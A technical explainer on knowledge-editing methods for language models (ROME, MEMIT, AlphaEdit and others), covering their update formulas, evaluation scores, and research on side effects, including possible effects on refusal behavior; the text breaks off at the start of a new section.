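# Side effects of knowledge editing on the safety and general behavior of language models

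## What a knowledge edit is and when it counts as value-neutral

Knowledge editing is a family of techniques for changing individual facts in a language model after its training has ended. A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues, and whatever it has picked up about the world lies in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Training stops on some date and the world carries on. Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, give the example of a model from 2019 that still assigns *Theresa May* a higher probability than *Boris Johnson* when a user asks who is prime minister of the UK. An edit should reverse that order and leave the model's other answers where they were, for instance its answer on which team Lionel Messi plays for. (Johnson's name has long since gone out of date too, so one correction is rarely the last.)

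Retraining the whole model for each such change costs too much. *Aging with GRACE* (Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022) puts the training of LLaMA, an early Meta model that is small by current standards, at 21 days on 2,048 graphics processors and more than $2.4 million. A developer can instead fine-tune the model, which means continuing its training briefly on the corrected answer alone. But Mitchell and colleagues note that a model trained on a single example tends to overfit: it may give the new answer to the exact question but miss a rewording, or change its answers to unrelated questions.

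Editing methods are supposed to avoid both failures while using few resources. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe them as changing specific facts "with limited side effects", but argue that the field has largely overlooked their safety risks. Developers also train a model's safety behavior, meaning how it responds where values matter: whether it refuses a harmful request, answers a harmless one, and avoids biased or deceptive answers. A company that corrects the name of a prime minister does not intend to change this behavior but may do so anyway, and the risk could be quite different after several thousand edits than after one.

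### Triples and the scope of an edit

Most editing methods represent a fact as a triple (s, r, o) of subject, relation and object. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of the Space Needle (subject), its location (relation) and Seattle (object). To test whether a model holds this fact, a researcher writes the subject and relation as a prompt, "The Space Needle is located in the city of", and checks whether the model continues with "Seattle". A knowledge edit keeps s and r and replaces o with a new object, o*.

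Editing one triple usually means changing the model's answers to many inputs. Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, define the scope of an edit as the set of inputs whose true answer the edit affects. For the prime minister edit, the scope includes rewordings of the question, the reverse question (which country does Boris Johnson lead?) and the true-or-false statement that Theresa May holds the office. Answers to all other inputs should stay the same. The difficult inputs are those near the edge of the scope. For example, after an edit to the class of the warship USS Lawrence, a question about the class of USS Sumner looks almost the same as one about USS Lawrence but should still get its old answer.

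An editor can use more than one triple to cover the whole scope. Meng and colleagues note that their method works in only one direction. They say a model stores "the landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" separately from "the Space Needle is the landmark in Seattle", so changing both takes two edits.

### Families of editors

Locate-and-edit methods find the layers of the network that seem to hold a fact and use a formula to change the weights there. Meng and colleagues introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which edits one fact at a time. MEMIT extends ROME to many facts at once, and AlphaEdit adds a restriction meant to preserve the model's existing knowledge.

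Learned editors are trained to produce weight changes instead of calculating them with a formula. MEND, introduced by Mitchell and colleagues in 2021, first trains small auxiliary networks on example edits. Given a new correction, these networks transform the weight change that ordinary fine-tuning would make into a more targeted one.

External memory methods leave the model's original weights unchanged. SERAC (Mitchell and colleagues, 2022) stores edits in a list outside the model. A classifier estimates the probability that a new question falls within the scope of a stored edit. If the probability is at least one half, a second, smaller model answers using that edit; otherwise, the original model answers as before. GRACE attaches its memory to a layer inside the network. Each entry holds the internal vector that an edited input produces, a replacement for the layer's output, and a radius.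 The replacement applies only to inputs whose vectors fall within that radius of the stored vector. *Editing the Mind of Giants*, a 2024 survey by Hsueh, Huang and colleagues, classifies GRACE under "additional parameters", since its entries are trained numbers rather than text, but GRACE also preserves the original weights.

In-context editing is even simpler. It puts the new fact, often with some worked examples, before the user's question. In *Persuasion Tokens for Editing Factual Knowledge in LLMs* (2026), the edit is text placed before a query such as "In which city is the Eiffel Tower?", and it succeeds if the model then gives the new city instead of Paris.

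These designs put safety behavior at risk in different ways. SERAC and GRACE can disturb a refusal only if their lookup wrongly matches the request to a stored edit. An in-context edit may change an answer in unintended ways, but only while the edit is in the prompt. Locate-and-edit methods and MEND change weights that the model uses to process all later text, so in principle they can affect its response to any request, even one unrelated to the edited fact. Most concern about side effects is therefore about editors that change weights.

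### One edit, a batch, a sequence

In the simplest test, a researcher edits one fact, examines the model, restores the original weights and moves on to the next fact. Developers would not maintain a real product this way. Cao, Cai and colleagues, in *On the Superimposed Noise Accumulation Problem in Sequential Knowledge Editing*, state the practical aim as continuous updating at low cost, which requires earlier edits to stay in place as new ones are added.

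Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, write this sequential editing as

M_t = E(M_{t−1}, S_t),

where E is the editor, S_t the facts that go in at step t, and M_{t−1} the model that all the earlier steps have left behind. If S_t contains one fact, each step is a single edit. If it contains many, each step is a batch edit, in which the editor writes all the facts in one operation. A batch can also stand alone, with no sequence around it.

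The choice between editing facts in batches and in sequence affects both speed and what a test can reveal. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), the MEMIT paper, reports that ROME took about four seconds per fact on GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, or more than twelve hours for 10,000 facts, while MEND processed the same number together in 98 seconds. Recent work tends to test both approaches. The AlphaEdit experiments in *Moir* (2026), for example, cover 5,000 to 20,000 facts in batches and 100 to 5,000 in sequence.

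### The three editing scores

Researchers grade an edit on efficacy (often called "reliability"), generalization, and specificity (often called "locality"). For example, consider record 1067 in CounterFact, a set of 21,919 test edits that Meng and colleagues built. It changes the stated location of Gazi University's headquarters from Ankara, the correct location, to Glasgow.

The efficacy test uses the edit's own prompt, "The headquarters of Gazi University is in". The edit passes if the model now gives Glasgow a higher probability than Ankara. The generalization test applies the same comparison to two rewordings, one of them "Gazi University is headquartered in". The specificity test uses ten prompts about other organizations with headquarters in Ankara, among them the Turkish Red Crescent and the broadcaster TRT Haber, and here Ankara must remain more probable than Glasgow. Meng and colleagues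 chose such neighbors because the model represents them internally much like the edited subject and an edit is most likely to unintentionally affect them.

The overall score is the harmonic mean of efficacy, generalization, and specificity, which a single low score pulls down sharply. An editor that scores 100 percent on efficacy and generalization but 10 percent on specificity has an ordinary average of 70 percent but a harmonic mean of 25 percent. A separate fluency measure tracks how varied the word sequences in the model's output are, so repetitive text scores low.

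All CounterFact edits are deliberately false. Before the edit, the model gives the true object a higher probability than the false one, so it cannot pass the test by giving an answer it already favored. ZsRE, the other standard dataset, consists of questions with true answers. One record contains a question about the year the Panzer 58 tank entered service (1958), a rewording of that question, and an unrelated question about when the Wave Hill walk-off ended, which tests specificity.

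The word "specificity" covers several different measurements. On CounterFact, Meng and colleagues test whether the model still gives the old object a higher probability than the new one. On ZsRE, they test whether the model answers an unrelated question correctly. A weak model can score low on this test even if the edit did no harm, so the score means little without the unedited model's score for comparison. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026) defines specificity as the share of neighboring prompts on which the prediction stays the same, whether or not it was right. The MEND paper by Mitchell and colleagues measures how much the model's full probability distribution shifts on unrelated inputs.

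*Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the strictest definition. It extends generalization to questions whose answers depend logically on the new fact, and it requires the edited model to match the original on every query about unrelated knowledge. If a request for help with a burglary counts as unrelated to an edit about Gazi University, an edit that fully meets this definition cannot change the model's refusal. But the scores cover only a sample of factual prompts, so they cannot establish whether an edit meets the definition for safety-related requests.

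### Tests from outside the field of editing

To look further, researchers run edited models through existing tests designed for other purposes. The tests below recur in the literature. They are informative only as a comparison between the model before and after editing.

| Test | What the model faces | What researchers count |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exam questions from dozens of school and university subjects | Correct answers, as a gauge of general knowledge |
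| Attack success rate (ASR) | Harmful requests, such as a request for help with a crime | The share that get an unsafe answer; higher is worse |
| XSTest | Harmless requests that sound dangerous (how to kill a Python process) beside truly unsafe ones | Refusals of each kind, since a good model refuses only the unsafe ones |
| TruthfulQA | Questions on which many people hold a false belief | True answers chosen over popular errors |
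| ToxiGen | Statements about social groups, some of them hateful | Correct sorting into toxic and harmless |
| BBQ | Questions about people from different social groups, often with too little information to answer | Answers that fall back on a stereotype |

ASR has no fixed set of questions, so its value depends on which harmful requests a team picks and on who or what judges the answers. Li and colleagues classify TruthfulQA and ToxiGen as safety benchmarks, scoring TruthfulQA by multiple-choice accuracy and ToxiGen by binary classification. Neither tests whether a model refuses harmful requests. A model's scores on both could stay the same even if it started giving instructions for fraud, or fall even if it refused as reliably as before.

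### Side effects, consequences and three separate claims

An edit is meant to change some of what a model says beyond the edited sentence. On their project website, Meng and colleagues imagine a model that learns that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. The model should then send the tower's visitors to Rome, which is a legitimate consequence of the new fact. It should not conclude that every other tourist attraction is there too. Placing the Louvre in Rome, for example, would be a side effect. When the new fact is false, as in CounterFact, the legitimate consequences are whatever would follow if it were true.

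An edit can also change safety behavior legitimately. Suppose an edit records that a regulator has withdrawn a painkiller because it damages the liver. A model that used to suggest the drug should now warn against it. An edit therefore counts as value-neutral if it changes the model's safety behavior only in ways that follow from the new fact. Mitchell and colleagues concede in the SERAC paper that the correct scope of an edit may be unknown or ambiguous. For example, if an edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, it is debatable whether the tower is still a symbol of France. The problem mostly disappears for refusals, because nothing about fraud or explosives follows from the address of a Turkish university.

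The statement that fact edits are value-neutral runs together three claims, and evidence against one of them may leave the others standing:

1. The format claim: an editor that accepts only triples can write only facts, so values have no way in.
2. The single-edit claim: one harmless factual edit leaves safety behavior unchanged.
3. The scale claim: thousands of harmless factual edits leave it unchanged as well.

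A triple can express a stereotype about a nationality or a false statement about a medicine as easily as the location of a head office, so an editor that takes triples will accept all of them. Meng and colleagues themselves warned that direct editing could add misinformation or bias to a model. Some editors don't require triples. The SERAC paper, for example, includes edits that specify a topic and an attitude, such as vaccines and "positive". Experiments must test whether editors write harmful content as readily as ordinary content, and how far it spreads after the edit.

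The other two claims concern harmless edits, whose content is an ordinary factual statement. The CounterFact record on Gazi University is false, but it still counts as harmless because it neither expresses prejudice nor agrees to a harmful request. The natural way to test the single-edit claim is to make one edit, run the safety tests, restore the weights, and repeat with other facts. The worst case is worth examining as well as the mean, because an average can hide a rare edit that does real damage.

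Confirming the single-edit claim would not settle the scale claim. Each edit in a sequence acts on a model that earlier edits have altered, and shifts too small to detect individually may add up. The scale claim is also harder to test because long sequences can cause general damage to the model. For example, a model that answers every prompt with an empty string would have an ASR of zero because it gives no unsafe answers, but this would not be evidence that the edits had preserved its values.

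## How ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit write a fact into the weights

ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit all change the same kind of weight matrix. Each method uses a different formula to change the matrix's output for an edited subject, such as Gazi University, while keeping its output for everything else nearly the same. The formula determines which other inputs the edit disturbs.

GPT-J and most other language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and keeps a vector for each one, called its hidden state, which passes through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention module adds information from earlier tokens to the hidden state, and a feed-forward module adds a transformation of the token's own vector. Locate-and-edit methods change the feed-forward modules, a choice based on an experiment by Meng and colleagues.

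### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues wanted to know which hidden states matter when GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion weights, recalls a fact. They gave it a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it should continue with "Seattle", and ran it three times:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally and the researchers save every hidden state.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for the subject before the first layer, so the model loses track of what the prompt is about and "Seattle" becomes unlikely.
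3. In the restored run, they repeat the corrupted run but copy one saved hidden state back into its place, then let the model carry on.

If restoring a single vector makes "Seattle" likely again, that vector carries information that the model needs for the answer. Its contribution is the indirect effect,

IE = P(Seattle | noise, one state restored) − P(Seattle | noise).

Across 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly, the noise cut the average probability of the correct object from 27.0 to 8.47 percent. Restoring a late hidden state at the end of the prompt recovered much of the lost probability, as expected, because the model computes its prediction from the last token. The new finding was that restoring the layer 15 state earlier in the prompt, at the last token of the subject (the fragment "le" in "Space Needle"), also raised the probability, by 8.7 percentage points on average.

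At that position the feed-forward modules had a larger effect than attention, 6.6 points against 1.6. Meng and colleagues measured both effects by restoring about ten neighboring layers at once, since restoring a single module's output had almost no effect. When they repeated the test with the feed-forward modules frozen in their corrupted state, restoring a hidden state in the lowest layers no longer helped, while restoring one higher up still did. This suggests that the feed-forward modules in between recall the fact. Freezing the attention modules made no such difference.

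The pattern is an average, and some facts don't follow it. For instance, when GPT-2 XL recalled where Mitsubishi Electric has its headquarters, the vector at "Mitsubishi" was decisive and the last word hardly mattered. Traces of GPT-J and the 20-billion-weight GPT-NeoX looked broadly similar, though attention in the first layers mattered more.

Meng and colleagues used these results to form a hypothesis about how a model recalls facts. A feed-forward module in the middle layers takes in a vector that stands for the subject and returns properties of that subject. Attention in higher layers then copies the properties to the end of the prompt, where the model uses them.

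### The feed-forward layer as a key-value memory

A feed-forward module contains two weight matrices. The first, followed by a nonlinear function, turns a token's hidden state into a longer vector k. The second matrix, W, turns k into the module's output, v = Wk, which the layer adds to the hidden state. Meng and colleagues treat W as a memory that stores pairs of vectors. The key k represents a subject, and the value v encodes information about that subject. If the columns of a matrix K are the keys and the columns of V are their values, the memory is accurate to the extent that WK ≈ V.

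Such a memory stores all its pairs in the same numbers rather than giving each pair its own slot. Because W is linear, its output for the sum of two keys is the sum of its outputs for each. If the key for Gazi University equaled the sum of two other keys, changing its value would also change the value for at least one of the others. Real keys have thousands of components and are rarely exact sums of other keys, but they do overlap.

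### ROME's key, value and update

ROME edits W in one layer. In GPT-2 XL this is layer 18, near the center of the feed-forward effects in the traces. ROME computes a key k* for the subject and a new value v*, then updates W so that the layer returns v* when it receives k*.

To get the key k, ROME runs the model on text that ends with "Gazi University" and records k at the last token. Since k also depends on the preceding words, ROME averages it over several texts with random openings. (The paper's main text gives 50 openings and the appendix 20.) Without any openings, ROME's overall score on CounterFact fell slightly, from 89.2 to 86.1.

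The key therefore represents only the subject. Averaging over the random openings cancels out the effect of the text before the name, and a GPT-style model has not yet processed the text after it. A question about the university's founding year will produce nearly the same key as one about its headquarters, so the layer will return the new value for both.

That leaves the value to encode the relation and the new object. ROME finds v* by gradient descent. It substitutes a trial vector z for the layer's output at the last subject token and, with all weights fixed, adjusts z to minimize

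L(z) = mean of −log P(Glasgow | prompt, z) + D_KL(P(· | "Gazi University is a", z) ‖ P(· | "Gazi University is a")).

The first term, averaged over the random openings, falls as "Glasgow" becomes more likely. The second term is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. It grows if the model begins to describe the university as a different kind of thing, a change that Meng and colleagues call essence drift. This penalty reduces essence drift but doesn't rule it out. After a ROME edit that made Microsoft the developer of the video game *Sonic Drift 2*, GPT-2 XL generated a sample in which Microsoft had used the game for years as a standard for Microsoft Office. L(z) also has no term for the subject's other properties, such as the university's founding year.

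The last step writes the pair into W. Meng and colleagues look for the matrix Ŵ that fits the old pairs as well as possible while returning v* for k* exactly:

minimize ‖ŴK − V‖² subject to Ŵk* = v*.

They assume that training has already left W as the best least-squares fit to the old pairs, which means that WKKᵀ = VKᵀ. Under the constraint, the best new matrix satisfies ŴKKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λk*ᵀ, where Λ is an unknown vector (a Lagrange multiplier). Subtracting the first equation from the second removes V, so an editor does not need to know which facts the layer already holds. Now write C for KKᵀ and r for v* − Wk*, the gap between the new value and the old one. The subtraction gives Ŵ − W = Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, and the requirement Ŵk* = v* fixes Λ. The complete update is

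Ŵ = W + r(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*).

C is the uncentered covariance of the keys, which measures how strongly ordinary text uses each direction in key space. ROME estimates C once, in advance, from a sample of text. Each edit then takes about two seconds on GPT-2 XL.

### Does causal tracing find the best layer to edit?

The name "locate-and-edit" suggests that an edit has narrow effects because it changes the place where the model stores the fact. Meng and colleagues found some evidence for this when they tried ROME at different layers and tokens of GPT-2 XL. On average, the edits worked best at the last token of the subject in the middle layers, where they had also found strong effects by tracing.

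Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested fact by fact whether tracing shows where to edit. If it does, a fact with a strong trace at layer 6 should be easier to change there than a fact with a weak one. They took 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completes correctly and edited each with ROME at nine layers. They measured success by the rewrite score, the increase in the false object's probability as a share of the largest possible increase.

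At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, facts with stronger traces had slightly lower rewrite scores (a correlation of −0.13). The correlation was close to zero at most other layers. Layer choice accounted for 94.7 percent of the variance in the scores, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8 percent.

Part of this may be a ceiling effect, since ROME's average rewrite score was above 96 percent at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. The 94.7 percent probably reflects ROME's failure at the last layer more than differences among the others. But Hase and colleagues found much the same with scores for paraphrases and neighboring subjects, on ZsRE, on GPT-2 XL, and with MEMIT and fine-tuning in place of ROME. They also tested other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening one that the model already knew. Tracing did best on a task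 that resembled tracing itself, in which the editor trained the model to give the true answer despite noise on the subject. Even there, it explained only about 3 percent more of the variance than the choice of layer alone.

They suggest this happens because a transformer accumulates information over many layers, so a change in one layer can override what the others contribute. Many of the facts traced to layers 16 to 20 of GPT-J, well above the layers that ROME and MEMIT edit, but the edits still changed them. This is compatible with the ROME paper's conjecture that any middle layer could store any fact, but fits less well with the idea that each fact has one location where an editor must intervene.

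Hase and colleagues still credit causal tracing with drawing attention to the last token of the subject, where ROME works better than at other tokens. They caution that they studied only simple facts and no model larger than GPT-J. Their result has nonetheless changed practice somewhat. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) cites it as a reason to try ROME directly across the layers of Mamba, a language model that is not a transformer.

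If an edit can succeed at almost any layer, its location can hardly explain why it doesn't affect unrelated text. That precision must come mostly from the key and from the update formula, in which C limits these side effects.

### How an edit leaks into other keys

After a ROME edit, the layer's output for any other key k moves by

(Ŵ − W)k = r · (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*).

The fraction is a single number that equals 1 when k = k*, so the layer returns exactly v* for the edited subject. It equals 0 when k has no overlap with k*, as measured through C⁻¹. For any other key, the edit adds some multiple of r to the layer's output. The disturbance therefore always lies along the direction that turned Ankara into Glasgow, though it is usually weaker and sometimes has the opposite sign. It can occur at any token of any text.

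To see what C does, suppose that keys have two components, that the edited subject has the key k* = (1, 1), and that two unrelated subjects have the keys (1, 0) and (0, 1). Suppose first that C is the identity matrix I, meaning that ordinary text uses both directions equally. Then C⁻¹k* = (1, 1) and the denominator is 2, so the edit adds 0.5r to the output for each unrelated key. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* prints ROME's update in this simplified form, without C, and says that ROME has no explicit mechanism for preserving other facts, but C is such a mechanism in the original formula.

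Now suppose a sample of ordinary text contains the key (1, 0) four times and the key (0, 1) once. C is then the diagonal matrix diag(4, 1), so C⁻¹k* = (0.25, 1) and the denominator is 1.25. The common key (1, 0) receives 0.25r/1.25 = 0.2r, and the rare key (0, 1) receives r/1.25 = 0.8r.

The two shares still add up to r, because k* is the sum of the two keys and the layer is linear. C only moves some of the disturbance from the common direction to the rare one. This reduces the total squared disturbance over the sample's five keys from 1.25 to 0.8 (in units of ‖r‖²), but it increases the disturbance to the rare key from 0.5r with no safeguard to 0.8r.

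The two-dimensional example exaggerates the problem. Most pairs of keys with thousands of components probably overlap much less, so a single edit should shift a typical unrelated output only slightly. Whether that shift changes the model's answer depends on how the later layers respond.

### MEMIT: many facts and several layers

ROME's exact constraint handles one pair at a time. To write thousands of facts together, *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* drops the constraint and minimizes the error on old and new pairs jointly:

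minimize ‖ŴK₀ − V₀‖² + ‖ŴK₁ − V₁‖².

Here K₀ and V₀ contain the old keys and values, and K₁ and V₁ the new ones. The solution adds to W the change

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹,

where R = V₁ − WK₁ has one column r for each new fact. C₀ is the average of kkᵀ over a sample of text, multiplied by a weight λ. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) treats ROME and MEMIT as two versions of the same objective. Both preserve old pairs while memorizing new ones, but ROME imposes the new pair as an equality and MEMIT only makes the error small.

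For a single fact, MEMIT's change is ROME's change multiplied by s/(1 + s), where s = k*ᵀC₀⁻¹k*. With k* = (1, 1) and C₀ = diag(4, 1), s is 1.25 and the factor is about 0.56. The output for the edited key moves only about 56 percent of the way to its new value, and the outputs for the unrelated keys change by about 0.11r and 0.44r.

A larger λ protects the old keys more but writes the new facts less completely. *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) runs MEMIT with the original λ of 15,000 on GPT-J but with 4,000 on a LLaMA model, so engineers tune λ for each model. In ROME's formula, the scale of C makes no difference because C appears in both the numerator and the denominator.

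When a batch contains many facts, an unrelated key picks up a share of r from each one. These shares may cancel or add up, depending on the keys and values. Two facts about the same subject also cause a problem. MEMIT, like ROME, computes the key from the subject alone, so the two facts have the same key but different values, and least squares produces a compromise between them. CounterFact rarely exposes this problem because it has 20,391 different subjects, almost as many as it has records.

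MEMIT also divides each edit among several layers. Causal tracing of GPT-J led its developers to choose layers 3 to 8. For each fact, MEMIT uses gradient descent to find a change δ in the hidden state at layer 8 that makes the model give the new object. It then updates the layers from the bottom up:

- At layer 3, MEMIT aims to supply one sixth of δ.
- At layer 4 it aims to supply one fifth of what is still missing, at layer 5 one quarter, and so on, which makes the contributions roughly equal.
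- At layer 8, it aims to supply whatever remains.

After each update MEMIT runs the model again, because a change in one layer alters the keys in all the layers above it. It divides the edit among several layers because earlier research had found edits to be more robust when the weights change less. The MEMIT settings in *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* similarly limit the length of δ to 0.75 times that of the original hidden state. The leak is proportional to r, so limiting the intended change also limits the disturbance to other keys. However, dividing the edit means that an unrelated token passes through an edited matrix in six layers instead of one.

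### AlphaEdit: editing only along unused directions

MEMIT computes an update that balances errors on the new facts against damage to the old ones. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) argue in *AlphaEdit* that earlier methods give the new facts too much weight, so damage accumulates as the edits continue. They instead leave the protected keys out of the trade-off and restrict the update to directions orthogonal to those keys.

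They start from a matrix K₀ of 100,000 protected keys and compute the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ. These are perpendicular directions in the space of keys, and the eigenvalue of each one measures how much the protected keys use it. The directions with an eigenvalue of zero make up the null space. If the columns of Û are these directions, the matrix P = ÛÛᵀ projects any vector onto the null space, and PK₀ = 0. For any change Δ it follows that

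(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀.

The layer's output for every protected key stays the same, however large Δ is. The same is true of any linear combination of protected keys, so the protection can also cover keys from text that was not sampled.

AlphaEdit then chooses Δ to

minimize ‖(W + ΔP)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖ΔP‖² + ‖ΔPK_p‖².

The first term writes the new facts, and the second keeps the change small. The third protects the facts that earlier steps in the sequence have written, whose keys are the columns of K_p. The resulting change to the weights is

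ΔP = RK₁ᵀP(K_pK_pᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹.

The projection P depends only on the protected sample, so an editor can compute it once and reuse it for every edit. Fang and colleagues say that adding the projection to MEMIT takes one line of code.

Suppose that, in the two-dimensional example, a projection P = diag(0, 1) fully protects the first direction. If the edit to k* = (1, 1) must still succeed exactly, the output for the key (1, 0) does not change, while the output for (0, 1) changes by r, compared with 0.8r under ROME. AlphaEdit's actual formula makes a smaller update because it penalizes ‖ΔP‖². With no earlier edits, it changes the outputs for these two keys by 0 and 0.5r, but it also moves the output for k* only halfway to its new value.

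The conflict is worse when the edited subject's key is similar to the protected keys. For example, k* = (1, 0.1) lies almost entirely in the protected direction. An exact edit would have to produce all of r from the small second component, so the unrelated key (0, 1) would receive 10r. AlphaEdit's penalty prevents such a large change, but the output for the edited key then moves by only about 1 percent of r. Real subjects seem to be less extreme, since Fang and colleagues report an efficacy of 98.9 percent on Llama 3 8B after 2,000 CounterFact edits.

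The guarantee holds exactly only for a true null space, and a model's keys may not have one. Fang and colleagues note that eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero in practice, and count every direction with an eigenvalue up to 0.01 as unused. The weight change therefore runs along directions that the protected text uses very little, rather than not at all. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* points out that the guarantee also depends on the editor having found the right token and module, and that it covers only one fixed sample of keys. The study reports that performance declined after about 5,000 sequential edits.

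### What text the safeguards protect

All three methods protect existing behavior only to the extent that a sample of text represents it. For ROME, Meng and colleagues ran random Wikipedia articles from May 2020 through the model and recorded the key vector at every token until they had 100,000. *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* reports that MEMIT uses 100,000 samples from Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Fang and colleagues say AlphaEdit's protected keys come from 100,000 subject-relation-object triples from Wikipedia. This differs from ROME's procedure, which includes every token, but under either description the protected sample is encyclopedia text.

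Such a sample may cover harmful requests and refusals poorly. This is an inference from the source of the text, and none of the figures above tests it. Wikipedia has articles about fraud and explosives, but it seldom includes a person asking for help with them and almost never an assistant refusing. Chat models also mark conversation turns with special tokens that an encyclopedia does not use. If the keys for such conversations lie largely in directions that Wikipedia rarely uses, they are like the key (0, 1) in the example. ROME and MEMIT would shift more of the disturbance toward them, and AlphaEdit would shift nearly all of it there.

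This inference may not hold, because a request for help with a burglary consists mostly of ordinary words, and their keys may be close to linear combinations of keys from Wikipedia. In that case AlphaEdit would protect them too, even though the sample contains no such request. A researcher could test this by collecting the keys that a chat model produces while it processes harmful requests and writes refusals, then calculating how much of each key lies in AlphaEdit's null space.

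The original experiments do not show whether editing damages refusal behavior. Meng and colleagues developed ROME on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, which were never trained to refuse requests and so had no refusal behavior to damage. Fang and colleagues compared hidden states before and after 2,000 edits on 1,000 factual prompts, and their other tests covered general abilities such as judging grammar and answering exam questions. An editor could add refusals to the protected sample, but protecting more directions leaves fewer for writing new facts.

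## What a single edit changes besides its target

Suppose an edit changes the Louvre's location in a model from Paris to Rome. The model should now say that the museum is in Rome, Italy, and still place the Sorbonne in Paris. In experiments, single edits have changed facts that should have stayed the same and failed to update others that should have changed. In rare cases, one edit has also left a model unable to write coherent text.

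### Changes to facts that should stay the same

In *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023) made this Louvre edit with ROME on GPT-2 Medium, which has 355 million weights. Afterwards, mentioning the Louvre in a prompt could make "Rome" appear in an unrelated answer. The edited model completed "Obama was born in" with "Rome". Words related to the new city, such as "Vatican", also became more likely. The researchers call such associations "loud facts".

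CounterFact's specificity test misses loud facts because its prompts mention neighboring subjects but not the edited one, and because it compares the probabilities of only the old and new objects, which ignores other answers such as "Vatican". Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues therefore built CounterFact+, which puts the edit sentence in front of each neighbor prompt. For example, one CounterFact edit changes the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux to English. The original test prompt is "The native language of Montesquieu is", and CounterFact+ adds a sentence before it saying that Darrieux's mother tongue is English. The correct answer to both prompts is French.

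The table gives the share of neighbor prompts on which GPT-J still preferred the true object to the new one.

| Version of GPT-J | CounterFact | CounterFact+ |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 83% | 63% |
| Fine-tuned in one layer, with a limit on the change | 79% | 54% |
| Edited with MEMIT | 82% | 40% |
| Edited with ROME | 79% | 33% |

The unedited model also loses 20 points on the harder test, CounterFact+, probably because the word "English" has just appeared in the prompt, so the fair baseline for an edited model is the unedited model's score on the same test. On CounterFact, ROME scores 4 points below that baseline and MEMIT 1 point below. On CounterFact+, the gaps are 30 and 23 points. The drop is larger for GPT-2 XL, which scores 14 percent after editing with ROME and 52 percent unedited. Constrained fine-tuning does less damage, but its edits carry over less well to rewordings of the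 edited fact.

Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues also used the Kullback-Leibler divergence to compare the full next-word distributions of the original and edited models. On GPT-J, adding the edit sentence to the prompt multiplied the divergence by about 5 for ROME and 11 for MEMIT, but by 1.6 for fine-tuning.

ROME's formula suggests an explanation, though the experiment did not test it. When "Louvre" appears in a prompt, the edited layer returns the new value vector, which ROME has optimized to make "Rome" likely. Attention in later layers may then carry that information to the end of the prompt, whatever the question is. This matters in practice because people often mention one thing to a chatbot and then ask about another.

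An edit can also damage other facts about the same subject, since ROME and MEMIT use one key for all of them. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) call the test for this damage relation specificity. For the Louvre, it would cover facts such as the year the museum opened. The researchers kept only successful edits and only questions the model had answered correctly beforehand. GPT-2 XL still answered an average of 37.6 percent of these questions correctly after a ROME edit, 39.1 percent after a MEMIT edit and 34.4 percent after a MEND edit.

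Hsueh and colleagues list much smaller losses for a similar test by Yao and colleagues, with scores of 79 percent for ROME and 87 percent for MEMIT. Both tests found some loss among the subject's other facts. Yao and colleagues used a modified version of CounterFact, while Cohen and colleagues drew their facts from the public database Wikidata, so the size of the loss depends on the questions.

An edit can change facts that a person would not connect with it. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) argues that unwanted effects come mainly from correlations in a model's latent space, the space of its internal vectors. This fits the key-value account, in which an edit also affects any input whose key overlaps with the edited one. A list of neighboring facts drawn up by people may therefore miss many of the facts at risk.

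Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Local Edits*, try to test this wider neighborhood without writing more prompts. Their benchmark, EVK-Bench, adds random noise to the vectors that represent a prompt's tokens before the first layer. The noise affects the subject, the relation or the whole prompt. The resulting inputs lie near the edited fact but usually match no real sentence. The researchers compare the model's final hidden state before and after editing for 6,000 such inputs. They score each pair by cosine similarity multiplied by 100, so 100 means the vector's direction did not change.

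On Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit scores 77.2 percent on ordinary CounterFact specificity and MEMIT scores 70.1 percent, but the two are almost level on the noisy inputs, at 83.3 and 83.7. On GPT-J, AlphaEdit keeps a small lead on the noisy inputs as well. These results support the suspicion that named neighbors give an incomplete picture, but they don't show how much one edit changes, since Liu and colleagues measured the models after 1,000 rounds of editing. A lower cosine similarity also doesn't necessarily mean a different answer, and some noisy versions of "Louvre" may still represent the Louvre, so the model's output should change for those.

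### Consequences that the model does not draw

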